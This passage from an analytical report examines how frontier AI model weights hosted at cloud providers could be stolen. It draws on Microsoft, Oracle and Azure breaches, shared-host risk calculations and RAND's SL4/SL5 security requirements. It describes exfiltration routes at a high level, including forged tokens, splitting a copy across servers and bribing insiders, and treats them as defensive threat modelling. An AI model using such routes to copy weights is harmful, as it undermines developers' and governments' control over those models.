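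The board concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Replacing keys on schedule would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023. The purchase of Affirmed also shows a risk of fast growth. A cloud company that is buying firms, hiring quickly or renting other companies' data centres, as most now are, can let an attacker in along with the new staff and machines.

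### Whether the stolen key could have reached weights

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023, so GPT-4's weights were presumably on Azure while Storm-0558 had the key. No public evidence shows that the group tried to take the weights. Microsoft was confident from its logs that the group used the key only to access email.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that, besides mail, the key would have worked on other Microsoft cloud applications, and on outside companies' applications that rely on Microsoft logins, if they accepted consumer accounts or failed to check tokens properly. Microsoft has not said publicly whether Azure's storage service had the same flaw as its mail service. If it did, the group could have forged a token in the name of an OpenAI engineer who was allowed to read the weights, and the storage service would have decrypted the files.

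A signing key for business accounts would have been far more dangerous, and the board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. Such a key would defeat several controls that a developer like Anthropic relies on. An attacker with a forged token skips the login, so requiring physical security keys and approved devices at login doesn't stop them. Making administrators log in again every hour achieves little if the attacker can forge a new token every hour. Requiring a second employee to approve access helps only if the approval takes place outside the provider's identity system, because otherwise the attacker can pose as both employees. A policy that rejects requests from unapproved networks would still work, unless the attacker also posed as an administrator who can change the policy.

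Like the documents Ding took, the State Department's emails were tiny compared with a frontier model's weights, which would take far longer to copy. Weights are also easier to monitor than mail. Big Yellow Taxi gave false alarms because people open their mailboxes from many devices and programs. Very few programs should ever read a frontier model's weights, so a developer can set an alert for any other program that does.

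An alert of this kind depends on the provider's logs. The State Department had them because it paid for Microsoft's premium licence, and few if any of the other victims did. Microsoft could switch on detailed logging for the others after the breach, but could not give them records of earlier activity. For example, Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the group had entered its mail on 21 June, and the department learned only from later logs that the group had entered on 6 June. A developer should have complete logs from its first day with a host and keep its own copy.

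### Russian hackers in Microsoft's mail

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another group had been reading its corporate email, including that of senior executives and security staff. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US government attributes it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Heal Security, the hackers got in by guessing a weak password on a Microsoft test account that had wide access privileges. The account had no second login step. The attack began in late November 2023, and Microsoft itself noticed it about six weeks later, on 12 January.

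Email is far removed from the machines that run models, and Microsoft first said that source code, AI systems and customers' data were safe. Nearly two months later, it disclosed that the group had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems, though it still reported no sign of access to the systems it hosts for customers. Early assurances like this are weak evidence because a provider can report only what it has found so far.

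The mail also gave the hackers a possible way into customers' accounts, because customers had emailed passwords and keys to Microsoft. The hackers tried to use stolen credentials to enter cloud accounts at the Department of Veterans Affairs and a State Department agency, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Microsoft’s Midnight Blizzard source code breach also impacted federal agencies*. A developer's engineers probably exchange a lot of mail with their host about network plans, faults and access. If that mail contained a working credential for an account that can read weights, an intruder in the host's office network would not need to break into anything else.

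RAND's OC2 attacker, a professional working alone, could easily guess a weak password. Few such attackers would have known how to get from a test account to executives' mail, but the first barrier was surprisingly low for one of the world's largest security companies.

### Oracle's denials

Oracle, which supplies computing capacity to OpenAI, had two incidents in early 2025. In March someone offered to sell about six million records, supposedly from Oracle's cloud login servers. Oracle told reporters that nobody had breached Oracle Cloud, but several customers then confirmed to journalists that samples of the data were genuine. In April Oracle wrote to customers that a hacker had taken usernames from two obsolete servers that had never been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current cloud service. Security researchers pointed out that Oracle's older service was called Oracle Cloud Classic,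 so the denial would be true only if "Oracle Cloud" excluded that service.

The seller claimed to have used a publicly known flaw, but Oracle has not confirmed how the hacker got in or how long the hacker had access. The company said the passwords on the servers were encrypted or scrambled, and so unusable. If that is right, the hacker would not have reached weights on Oracle's current machines. Those weights would have been at risk if a customer had kept the same credentials when it moved to the newer service, or if the hacker could break the encryption.

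Oracle's health-records business had a separate breach. Sometime after 22 January 2025, someone used stolen customer credentials to enter old servers that Oracle had not yet moved to its cloud. Oracle discovered the breach about a month later. The servers held patients' records and had no evident connection to the machines Oracle rents out for AI.

Like the 2016 signing key, the systems involved in both cases were old and due to be replaced. An AI-focused cloud is too young to have many such systems, which is an advantage over the hyperscalers, though perhaps a temporary one.

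### Two flaws in Azure in November 2026

Microsoft confirmed two more breaches in November 2026. One involved Entra Connect Health, a service that monitors customers' login systems. *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft introduced a flaw into the service on 23 July, discovered it on 9 November and fixed it ten days later, which left it open for almost four months. Attackers used it to read administrators' email addresses and basic facts about tenants, such as their names and regions, but could not change anything. Nobody could have copied weights with that access. However, the attackers learned which people were most worth deceiving, and *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) warns of phishing.

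The other breach exposed working credentials. Azure API Management is a gateway that passes requests to a customer's software services, so it often has to hold the passwords and keys for those services. An unidentified attacker used a flaw in older versions of the gateway to obtain customers' secrets. The affected organisations included the Norwegian energy companies Equinor and Skagerak Energi (Antoniuk, 2026, *Norway says hackers exploited Microsoft security flaw to attack energy firms*).

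A customer appears to have noticed first here too. Equinor detected an attack on 17 November and, according to Norway's National Security Authority, played a key role in finding the flaw. Microsoft told customers that it identified the problem on 18 November, and it closed the access the next day. Microsoft has not said how many customers were exposed, and it is unclear how long the attackers had been using the flaw.

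Closing the flaw did not cancel the stolen credentials. In *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (Zorz, 2026), the security researcher Anders Kristiansen explains that a thief may be able to use them directly on the service behind the gateway. The Norwegian authority advised everyone who uses the gateway to assume that their secrets had been stolen and to replace them all. Most customers can't check whether an attacker read their secrets, because the route the attackers most likely used leaves nothing in the customer's logs, according to *Hunting the APIM Classic compromise with the logs you have* (TobyG, 2026).

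An attacker could have used this flaw to reach weights, but only if a developer had also made a mistake. A gateway in front of a model needs permission only to send it questions, so a thief who took a properly limited key could have used the model but not copied it. Microsoft says the exposed customers had not followed its advice on network settings or had kept secrets in the gateway instead of in Microsoft's separate key vault. As in the Capital One theft, the customer's insecure set-up made things worse, but this time the provider's software also had a flaw.

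Reports of a "cloud breach" often concern only a customer's account. In March 2026 attackers took data from European Commission websites hosted by Amazon. They had compromised the Commission's account, not Amazon's cloud, according to webhosting.today's *European Commission confirms AWS account breach* (2026). A spokesman also described the target as the Commission's account, according to Insurance Journal's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026). Later that year, someone advertised records from McDonald's, Vodafone and other large companies that used Azure. The seller claimed to have used previously leaked credentials, according to ThaiCERT's *Fortune 500 Organizations Fall Victim to Azure Data Theft Campaign*. Neither case is evidence about how well Amazon or Microsoft protects its own systems.

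### Why a long list of breaches can mislead

Hyperscalers account for most of the well-documented intrusions into cloud providers, but that does not show they are more dangerous than smaller hosts. They have millions of customers, including governments, so spies have more reason to attack them. They also have more staff looking for intruders and more customers who might notice one.

Nobody has the real figures, but an invented example shows how public breach counts can mislead. Suppose that over ten years a hyperscaler has ten serious intrusions, discovers eight and makes six public, while a small cloud has four, discovers one and tells only the customers concerned. The public would count six breaches at the hyperscaler and none at the small cloud, although the hyperscaler missed a fifth of its intrusions and the small cloud missed three-quarters. If the small cloud had only a few dozen customers,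 each intrusion might also expose a much larger share of them.

The breaches still show that states attack these companies repeatedly and sometimes succeed, even against a company with Microsoft's resources. The intruders look for identity systems and keys, because these give access to many customers' data at once. They can stay undetected for weeks, long enough to copy a model even under the 100-megabit limit discussed earlier.

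None of these intruders is known to have taken weights, but that is little reassurance, because intruders can choose their targets. Storm-0558 could have opened far more mailboxes than it did. Microsoft thinks the group limited itself to avoid detection, and the Cyber Safety Review Board thinks it also gave priority to urgent, high-value information, such as mail about the secretary of state's coming visit to Beijing. The same group might choose a frontier model today, so a developer can't estimate its own risk by dividing the number of victims by the number of customers.

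Customers were the first to notice two of the most serious breaches, which supports both sides of the argument. It counts against hyperscalers' monitoring, one of the main reasons to pay for a hyperscaler. But apart from the AI developer itself, a small cloud may have no customer as capable of spotting a breach as the State Department, so the developer would probably have to do more of the monitoring, with poorer logs.

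### What providers can keep to themselves

A provider may report no breaches because none happened or because it had no duty to report them. The standard public list of software flaws gives each one a CVE number so that defenders and researchers can refer to the same flaw. Providers often don't request a number when they can fix a flaw in their own cloud without customers doing anything. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would publish numbers for critical flaws of this kind, but the Atlantic Council points out that each company decides which flaws are critical.

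A flaw without a CVE number cannot go into the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which had 1,551 entries in March 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Azure API Management Flaw Let Attackers Walk Off With Stored Secrets* (2026) reports that the flaw in Azure API Management had no number as of 24 November, although attackers had used it and customers had to replace their secrets. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists a flaw in another Azure service that got a number in February with no known attacks. Counting CVE numbers would therefore include this flaw but miss the one that attackers used.

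Microsoft sent its notice about the gateway privately to customers. Antoniuk notes that Microsoft's public advice on replacing credentials, published on 21 November, did not explicitly acknowledge the flaw. The Atlantic Council cites Oracle's handling of a 2025 incident to show that a company can refuse to acknowledge a breach when no policy requires it to.

A provider's public explanation of a breach can be wrong even when it is detailed. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that Storm-0558 had probably found the signing key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November but did not correct its public account until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. For six months, customers had reason to think that Microsoft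 had identified the weakness and fixed it.

The correction might never have come without the board, which the US government dissolved in early 2025. The board was always limited because it relied on companies' cooperation and could not compel them to give evidence. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to restore it with enough staff and the power to compel evidence. Until then, no equivalent American body will publish an account of the November 2026 breaches.

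A developer can avoid depending on public reports by requiring in its contract that the host promptly report any intrusion into the host's identity system or control plane, whether or not the host believes the intruder touched the developer's data. Customers as large as Anthropic or OpenAI have the bargaining power to demand this and may already have done so. If they have, they know much more than the public about which hosts have had intrusions.

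### Is Microsoft the weakest of the three?

In a postscript to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka wrote that people generally consider Microsoft's data centres substantially less secure than Google's or Amazon's, and guessed that hosting Claude at Microsoft had put the weights within reach of many attackers weaker than states. Habryka gave no evidence, and put the point in a postscript because of low confidence in it.

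The Cyber Safety Review Board provides much better evidence. It spoke to the other large cloud companies and found that their identity systems had controls that Microsoft's lacked and that could have blocked or detected the 2023 attack. It also found that the other companies had all tried to design their systems around the lessons of the 2009 attack, while Microsoft had not done enough. The State Department, a major customer, seems to have reached a similar view. After the breach, it began moving stored data to other clouds, including Amazon's and Google's, according to Holmes, in *Microsoft Security Breaches Rile U.S. Government Customers*. The escorts who pasted commands for engineers in China also count against Microsoft.

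There are reasons to discount some of this evidence. The board examined Microsoft's failures in detail but learned about the other companies largely from interviews, and a company describing its own security in an interview will usually sound better than one under investigation. Microsoft also runs mail for many governments, which attracts spies who might have less interest in Amazon's customers. None of these intrusions involved breaking into a data centre, so they are not evidence for what Habryka said about the buildings.

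Microsoft says that it has changed. In November 2023 it launched a company-wide programme called the Secure Future Initiative, and in 2024 it tied part of senior executives' pay to security and told staff to put security ahead of new features. Its progress reports from September 2024 and April 2025 describe work equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers. Several of the measures directly address the failures described above:

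- Microsoft now keeps its signing keys in dedicated secure hardware and replaces them automatically.
- It moved the system that signs consumer tokens onto machines with confidential computing.
- It keeps security logs for at least two years.
- It removed more than six million unused tenants, the kind of forgotten account that let in the Russian hackers.
- It gives customers more detailed logs without an extra charge.

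Joyce (2024), a member of the board, supports part of this account. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce reports seeing Microsoft make a significant effort to clear out old technology and improve basic security. Joyce wrote this in April 2024, when it was too early to judge the results.

The measures are sensible, and a repeat of the 2023 attack is probably much harder now, but the November 2026 breaches came three years into the programme. During that time Microsoft introduced the Entra flaw in a service connected to the identity system it had made a priority. Amazon and Google may have had similar flaws and fixed them quietly, but Microsoft is still more likely than not the weakest of the three at protecting identities and credentials, based on the public evidence. That evidence is too weak to rank the three on physical security, or to show whether Amazon or Google is safer. Amazon has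 no publicly known intrusion comparable to Microsoft's in 2023, but it could have had one that nobody detected or disclosed.

The difference matters even if it is fairly small. In the invented example used earlier, each hyperscaler added a 1% risk of theft a year, and a developer using three had a total risk of 5.9%. If Microsoft added 2% instead, the total would be 6.8%, and leaving Microsoft out would lower it to 4.9%. A developer that already sells through Azure has commercial reasons to accept the extra risk. For a model it has not released, which needs only one host, security is a modest reason to choose Amazon or Google.

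## One failure that exposes several developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use computing capacity from some of the same companies, so one flaw or breach could expose several frontier models at once. It could start in a login system that all of a provider's customers use, in a service that fails to isolate customers from one another, or in software that many providers run. Researchers have found a serious flaw of each kind since 2021.

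### A login system that every tenant shares

Microsoft's Entra ID checks logins for organisations that use Azure and Microsoft's office software. In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in it (CVE-2025-55241). His *One Token to rule them all* explains that Microsoft's services used undocumented tokens to act on a user's behalf, and that an old part of Entra did not properly check which tenant a token came from. A token from Mollema's own test tenant therefore worked in other tenants.

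An attacker could have used the flaw to pose as the top administrator of almost any organisation on Entra, and then taken control of everything the organisation kept on Azure. If an AI developer's weights were there, the attacker could have given a new account permission to read them. The developer's own login rules, such as requiring an approved device, did not apply to these tokens. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

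Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide by 17 July without any action by customers. Microsoft told The Stack, a technology news site, that it had found no evidence of abuse. This is only weak evidence that nobody read administrators' names and settings, because reading them left no logs. It is stronger evidence that nobody reached model weights, because an attacker would probably have had to change permissions first, and changes usually left an entry in the customer's audit log. The entry looked like an administrator's work, but defenders could search for its mismatched names.

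### A database that did not keep tenants apart

Azure Cosmos DB is a managed service, meaning that Microsoft runs the database software for its customers. In August 2021 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that a flaw in one of its add-ons let any Azure customer obtain the main keys to other customers' databases. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, someone with these keys could read, change or delete everything in a database.

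Wiz told Microsoft on 12 August, and Microsoft switched off the add-on within 48 hours. Any keys already copied would still have worked, so Microsoft advised more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers to replace theirs. Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) states that the company's investigation found nobody had used the flaw to access customers' data. Wiz noted that the flaw had been open for months and said it did not know whether anyone had exploited it.

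A developer is unlikely to keep weights in a database like this, because weights are very large files that belong in a storage service. The database might have held passwords for other systems, or records of where the weights were stored. The same kind of flaw in the storage service would be much more dangerous.

Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, published in July 2026, describes a later and much broader flaw in Cosmos DB. A single key could open every database in the service, in every region, including databases that customers had closed off from the internet. Microsoft also stores data for Entra ID, its login system, in Cosmos DB, so an attacker might have been able to move from the database to Entra ID and then to other tenants' files, though Wiz describes attacks on other services only as a possibility. Microsoft blocked the entry point two days after Wiz reported it in November 2025, but did not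 finish replacing the underlying design until July 2026. It found no sign of misuse in its access logs.

Some flaws of this kind pose little real danger. An attacker could have exploited another one in Cosmos DB only by guessing a 128-bit random number within an hour, and Microsoft (2022) fixed the flaw two days after learning of it.

### The same software in many clouds

Two developers on different clouds can still be exposed to the same flaw if both clouds run the same software. For example, services at all the major clouds use Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to Nvidia's chips. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a program inside a container take full control of the machine underneath. A customer renting part of a shared machine could have used the flaw to copy the models of every other customer on it.

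The flaw exposed one machine at a time, so an attacker first needed a container on the right machine. That would have been hard against a frontier developer that rents whole machines, because no other customers share them. The attacker would probably have had to trick the developer into running a malicious container itself. The flaw did not expose copies of Claude on Amazon's and Google's own chips, since those chips don't use Nvidia's toolkit.

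Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at a hacking contest in Berlin, and Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July. Each operator then had to install the fix. A year later, several of the AI-focused clouds that Nanos and colleagues tested still had not. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes an assessment by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation. That assessment is weaker evidence than Microsoft's search of its own logs, because no single company has the logs of every operator that used the toolkit.

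More flaws like this probably exist. The Atlantic Council warns that independently built clouds can have similar weaknesses because they depend on the same open-source software or use similar designs. When a researcher finds a flaw in one cloud, nobody systematically checks whether the others have it too.

### Which developers share a host

Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed contracts with at least four of the same companies.

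| Host | Frontier developers with capacity there |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Google | Google itself, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| CoreWeave | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| SpaceX | SpaceX itself, Anthropic |

Meta also uses both its own clusters and cloud providers to train and run frontier models, according to its statement in SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ Quotes*.

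Contracts don't show where each set of weights is stored, so the real overlap could be smaller than the table suggests. It could also be larger, because hyperscalers rent servers from smaller AI-focused clouds, and developers that choose different hyperscalers may still end up using the same one of these smaller companies.

### Fewer thefts, but all at once

Sharing a cloud can make thefts rarer while making it more likely that several developers lose their weights together. Some invented numbers illustrate this, leaving out theft routes that remain at the developers themselves, such as bribed employees.

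Suppose three developers each keep their weights at their own site, and each site independently has a 4% chance of theft a year. The expected number of thefts is 3 × 0.04, or 0.12 a year. The chance that at least one developer loses its weights is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. The chance that all three do is 0.04³, or 0.0064%.

Now suppose all three move to one cloud, which has a 1% chance a year of a breach that exposes every tenant. The expected number of thefts falls to 0.03 a year, a quarter of what it was. But the chance that all three lose their weights in the same year rises to 1%, about 156 times what it was.

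| Arrangement | Expected thefts a year | At least one developer loses its weights | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer at its own site | 0.12 | 11.5% | 0.0064% |
| All three on one cloud | 0.03 | 1% | 1% |
| Each developer on a different cloud | 0.03 | 3.0% | 0.0001% |
| All three on the same three clouds | 0.09 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Sharing hosts makes joint losses likely. If each developer chose a different cloud, they would expect as few thefts as on one shared cloud, but they would almost never lose all three models together. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the last row. If they keep complete copies with all the same hyperscalers, a breach of any one of those companies could expose both developers' models.

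The smallest figures in the table are too optimistic because they assume that separate sites share no weaknesses. Even a 0.1% annual chance that a flaw in software they share exposed all three private sites would raise their chance of a joint loss from 0.0064% to about 0.106%. That is about 17 times as high, but still well below the 1% for a shared cloud.

### Why a breach may expose only some tenants

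Real breaches often affect only some of a provider's customers. Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered in October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials. The company said this affected a "limited number of customer accounts" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Later that month, hackers also reached its development machines through another company's cloud.

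The customers lost different things. Fireworks found that the breach had affected passwords, keys, datasets and "incomplete models" for some accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). At Notion, which makes workplace software, the hackers got chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of customers' workspaces, Arghire reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to some stored records. Those records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered software extension, according to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026).

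A flaw in a shared cloud may not expose every tenant equally. The 2021 Cosmos DB flaw exposed only customers who had a particular add-on switched on, and a firewall gave some of them extra protection. Mollema thought the Entra flaw probably did not reach from the public cloud into Microsoft's separate national clouds, because those sign their tokens with their own keys. An attacker may also leave some tenants alone to avoid notice, as the group with Microsoft's stolen signing key apparently did in 2023.

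If a breach of the shared cloud has only a 50% chance of exposing each developer, independently of the others, the chance that all three lose their weights falls from 1% to 0.125%. That is still about 20 times the figure for separate private sites. Each developer's chance of exposure in a breach would have to be below about 19% for the loss of all three sets of weights to be less likely on the shared cloud than at the private sites.

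But the developers' chances of exposure probably aren't independent. Frontier developers need similar storage and large numbers of the same chips, and an attacker seeking one model would have good reason to look for the others. So the fact that a failure exposes only some customers may protect three AI developers less than it protected most of Fireworks' customers.

### How much worse is it to lose all three?

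Losing several models together isn't always worse than losing them separately. Frontier models have similar abilities, so a criminal who wants help with hacking gains most from the first model and much less from the next two. If this kind of misuse is the main worry, the best measure is the chance that at least one model is stolen, which is 1% on the shared cloud instead of 11.5%.

A state trying to catch up in AI has more use for all three models. It could compare how different companies built them and combine their strengths. It would also have caught up with every leading developer at once. If it stole from only one developer, the other two might still have better models that only they and their customers could use, including for defence. Recovery would also be harder, because all three developers would be investigating and replacing keys at the same time, with help from the same host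 and many of the same outside specialists.

With the invented numbers, one shared cloud is worse than three private sites only if losing all three models counts as a harm of more than about 12, where losing one counts as 1 and losing two counts as 2. That is four times the harm of three separate losses, which seems too high. If all three developers use the same three clouds, the threshold drops to about 4, a third more than the harm of three separate losses. A government worried about a foreign competitor could easily think the harm is that large.

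Developers have little reason to prevent joint losses. Anthropic would suffer if someone stole Claude, but most of the extra harm from losing Claude and GPT together would fall on other people. If one hyperscaler looks safest, each developer has good reason to choose it, even though they would be safer as a group if they spread out. Unreleased models would be the easiest to spread across hosts, since each needs only one. But two competitors might have to tell each other or a government which hosts they use, and that information would also help a thief.

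### Whether several models draw stronger attackers

The calculations so far keep the chance of a breach at 1% however many developers use the cloud. That chance could rise with the number of developers, because an attacker can justify spending more on a break-in that exposes more models. A $10 million operation, the most RAND allows for an OC4 attack, costs only about $3.3 million per model if it exposes three models instead of one. Attackers also risk losing a zero-day each time they use it, since defenders may notice and fix the flaw, and that risk is more worth taking for three models than for one.

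Some evidence suggests that models attract hackers to the companies that host them. Fireworks blames its breaches on a group that sells stolen access to AI models, though Bot Mutiny could not check this. The Atlantic Council points out that clouds hold weights, training data and research methods together, which makes them a valuable target. Neither source shows that adding another developer increases the number or skill of the attackers.

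The shared cloud would lose its advantage in expected thefts if its chance of a breach rose from 1% to 4%. A fourfold rise seems unlikely at a hyperscaler, because states already attack hyperscalers for other customers' data, but it seems much more plausible at a small AI-focused cloud. A developer choosing a small cloud should therefore count the presence of another frontier developer as a risk, even if the two never share a machine.

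### One repair can protect everyone

A shared host also lets the provider protect every tenant with one repair. Microsoft closed the Entra flaw for all its customers in three days. To fix the flaw in Nvidia's toolkit, three developers running their own data centres would each have had to notice the bulletin, test the new version and install it. Sharing a host therefore helps protect against criminals who look for unpatched machines after a flaw is published.

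It helps much less against an attacker who finds the flaw first, as someone could have done in the months before Wiz reported the 2021 Cosmos DB flaw.

Detection can work the same way. If each of three developers had an independent 30% chance of noticing an intruder in time, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. This helps the others only if the intruder hasn't reached their weights yet and the host warns them quickly. A contract that requires the host to report intrusions should therefore also cover those that a competitor notices first. The host need not name the competitor, but it should tell the other developers which of the host's systems the intruder reached, so they know which keys to replace and which logs to search.

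## Whether any arrangement stops the most capable states

Anthropic and OpenAI can probably stop most criminals from stealing their weights, but neither is ready for the best-resourced intelligence services. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed both companies at or just below SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal groups and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who formerly worked for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both developers' security, said on the record that neither fully reaches SL3.

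Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but less reason to doubt the conclusion about states, which Anthropic shares. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine new zero-days into a single attack, and that no frontier developer can stop either. Earlier that year, attacksurfaceai had also rated the frontier developers at roughly SL3.

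A reviewer could reach "just below SL3" from public facts alone, because Amazon's access to the weights on Bedrock conflicts with RAND's list for SL3. RAND doesn't intend its lists as a pass-or-fail test, so a developer might stop the same attackers in other ways. SL4 and SL5 are much further from how cloud companies normally work.

### What SL4 would change

SL4 is meant to stop most of the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies. At this level, RAND wants the weights kept in a protected area, which can be one machine or a whole data centre, with only a few tightly controlled outside connections. In a shared data centre, the developer's hardware needs at least its own room. Traffic in and out must pass through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs.

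RAND suspects that standard cloud service can't meet these requirements, though "a more boutique service" might. It also calls for a clear policy that third parties never enter the protected area. Taken literally, this policy would exclude the host's own technicians, so the developer's staff would have to do repairs.

The limit on output is the hardest requirement to meet for a company that sells its model's responses. RAND suggests that the data leaving the protected area each year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights, and that hardware such as a slow cable should enforce the limit. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. At four bytes per token, the whole area could send out about 800 tokens a second, compared with three million under the 100-megabit limit discussed earlier.

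If a developer treated each server as a separate protected area with its own allowance for outgoing data, a thief who controlled many servers could take a different piece of the model from each. With 2,000 servers, the combined allowances would let the thief remove a complete copy in under four days.

Some of RAND's experts thought output limits extremely useful and easy for legitimate users to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A limit of 5% a year looks workable for a research site but close to impossible for a popular public service.

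### A draft standard for SL5

The most detailed public plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group, founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, are named in the draft's acknowledgements, which does not mean that either company endorses it. A roadmap is also planned, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosts the group.

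The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, adapted from the American government's standard catalogue. It covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as new buildings and new chips. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it.

The customer Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is an AI company whose models are close to doing its research without human help. They expect such a company to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The protected network therefore has no internet connection and no public users.

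Under this draft, a model on general sale can't reach SL5, whoever owns the data center. The choice of host can affect whether a model reaches SL5 only if the developer keeps the model to itself. The host would then have to provide five groups of controls.

### One building with no outside connection

Every program that reads the weights has to run in a "Weight Enclave", a closed network inside a single building. A developer may have enclaves in several buildings but may not connect them directly by network. To move data that exceeds an enclave's outgoing limit, the developer has to carry it between enclaves on encrypted disks.

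Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that some kinds of training could get around the problem by moving disks between sites once a day to exchange updates.

A hyperscaler's public control plane could not connect to the machines here, so the hyperscaler would lose much of what makes it useful. It could run a separate control plane inside the building, and Amazon has relevant experience from its clouds for secret and top-secret work. A developer with one building and no other tenants needs far less software. The hyperscaler and the developer seem about equally well placed, although the developer would have more to learn about running the site.

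### A physical cap on outgoing data

The draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices the theft. It does not specify a maximum rate, because the right limit depends on the attacker and the model's size. It assumes that the model is much larger than the results researchers need to take out. To reduce the data leaving the enclave, a developer could remove the model's reasoning text or summarise results inside it.

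RAND suggests that no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave an isolated SL5 network, and that several people should approve every transfer. At that rate, removing a 2-terabyte model compressed to half a terabyte would take ten months. A patient spy might wait that long, so the approvals matter as much as the limit.

The developer can more easily meet this requirement in its own building, where it can put its own equipment on every cable. In a hyperscaler's building, it would have to persuade the provider to accept the same limit on maintenance connections.

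### Two vetted people in the room

The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. People cleared for the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, but at least two of them must be present at all times. Anyone else, including a supplier's technician, must have one of them as an escort. This is much stricter than Microsoft's system of digital escorts.

A person seeking the highest clearance fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, and investigators interview the person and their references. The company repeats the screening every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt this is enough, because a private company cannot search everything a government can.

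RAND's experts had good reason to worry about people. They estimated the chance that one operation could make useful progress towards the weights by each method, at an average technology company with only basic security:

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Threatening an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

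These estimates are expert opinions about a weakly defended company, and the experts disagreed more about recruiting people than about hacking. The estimates still suggest that a state could get past excellent software defenses by recruiting one suitable employee, unless the developer prevents any single employee from removing the weights.

A hyperscaler that does classified government work has an advantage in vetting because it already has cleared staff and a relationship with the agencies that clear them. But the government granted those clearances for its own work and might not let the company use them to guard a commercial model. A developer running its own smaller site would have to vet fewer people, but it would have to build its screening programme almost from nothing.

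### Chips that do not trust the server

In an ordinary AI server, the main processor controls the AI chips, so an attacker who controls the processor may be able to read the data on the chips. The draft requires AI chips that can block such access themselves. The chips must encrypt the data they send one another, run only code with an approved signature, and resist or detect physical tampering.

Current chips lack security features needed to stop the most capable states. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area in the main processor to isolate their memory, and Nvidia's security promises exclude physical attacks. Buyers can't add the missing features later, because the manufacturer has to include them before it finalises the design. Developers therefore have to ask for them years before the chips arrive.

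Amazon and Google design their own AI chips and could include these features. Anthropic can only ask them to, though a customer that buys gigawatts of capacity has considerable influence. If Anthropic used a host's chips, it would still have to trust the host's design. Inspection reduces this problem a little, and the draft calls for developers to test a sample of chips before accepting them and to check critical hardware with methods such as X-rays.

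### A building designed for secrets

The protected area must follow many of the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. It has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and normally no windows. People enter one at a time through two interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store secret material.

The building also has to block radio signals, because electronics emit faint signals that can reveal what they are processing. Inside an enclave, the racks need 100 decibels of shielding over a wide range of frequencies, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether full shielding is necessary. They also ask whether certification by a company's own head of security, which the draft allows, means much without government accreditation.

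Hyperscalers have more experience with this kind of work. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned online guide, uses IL6, the Defense Department's standard for clouds that hold secret data, as the starting point for SL5. A provider that already meets IL6 would therefore have less left to do. But its existing commercial buildings may be of little use, because the shielding should be part of the original construction.

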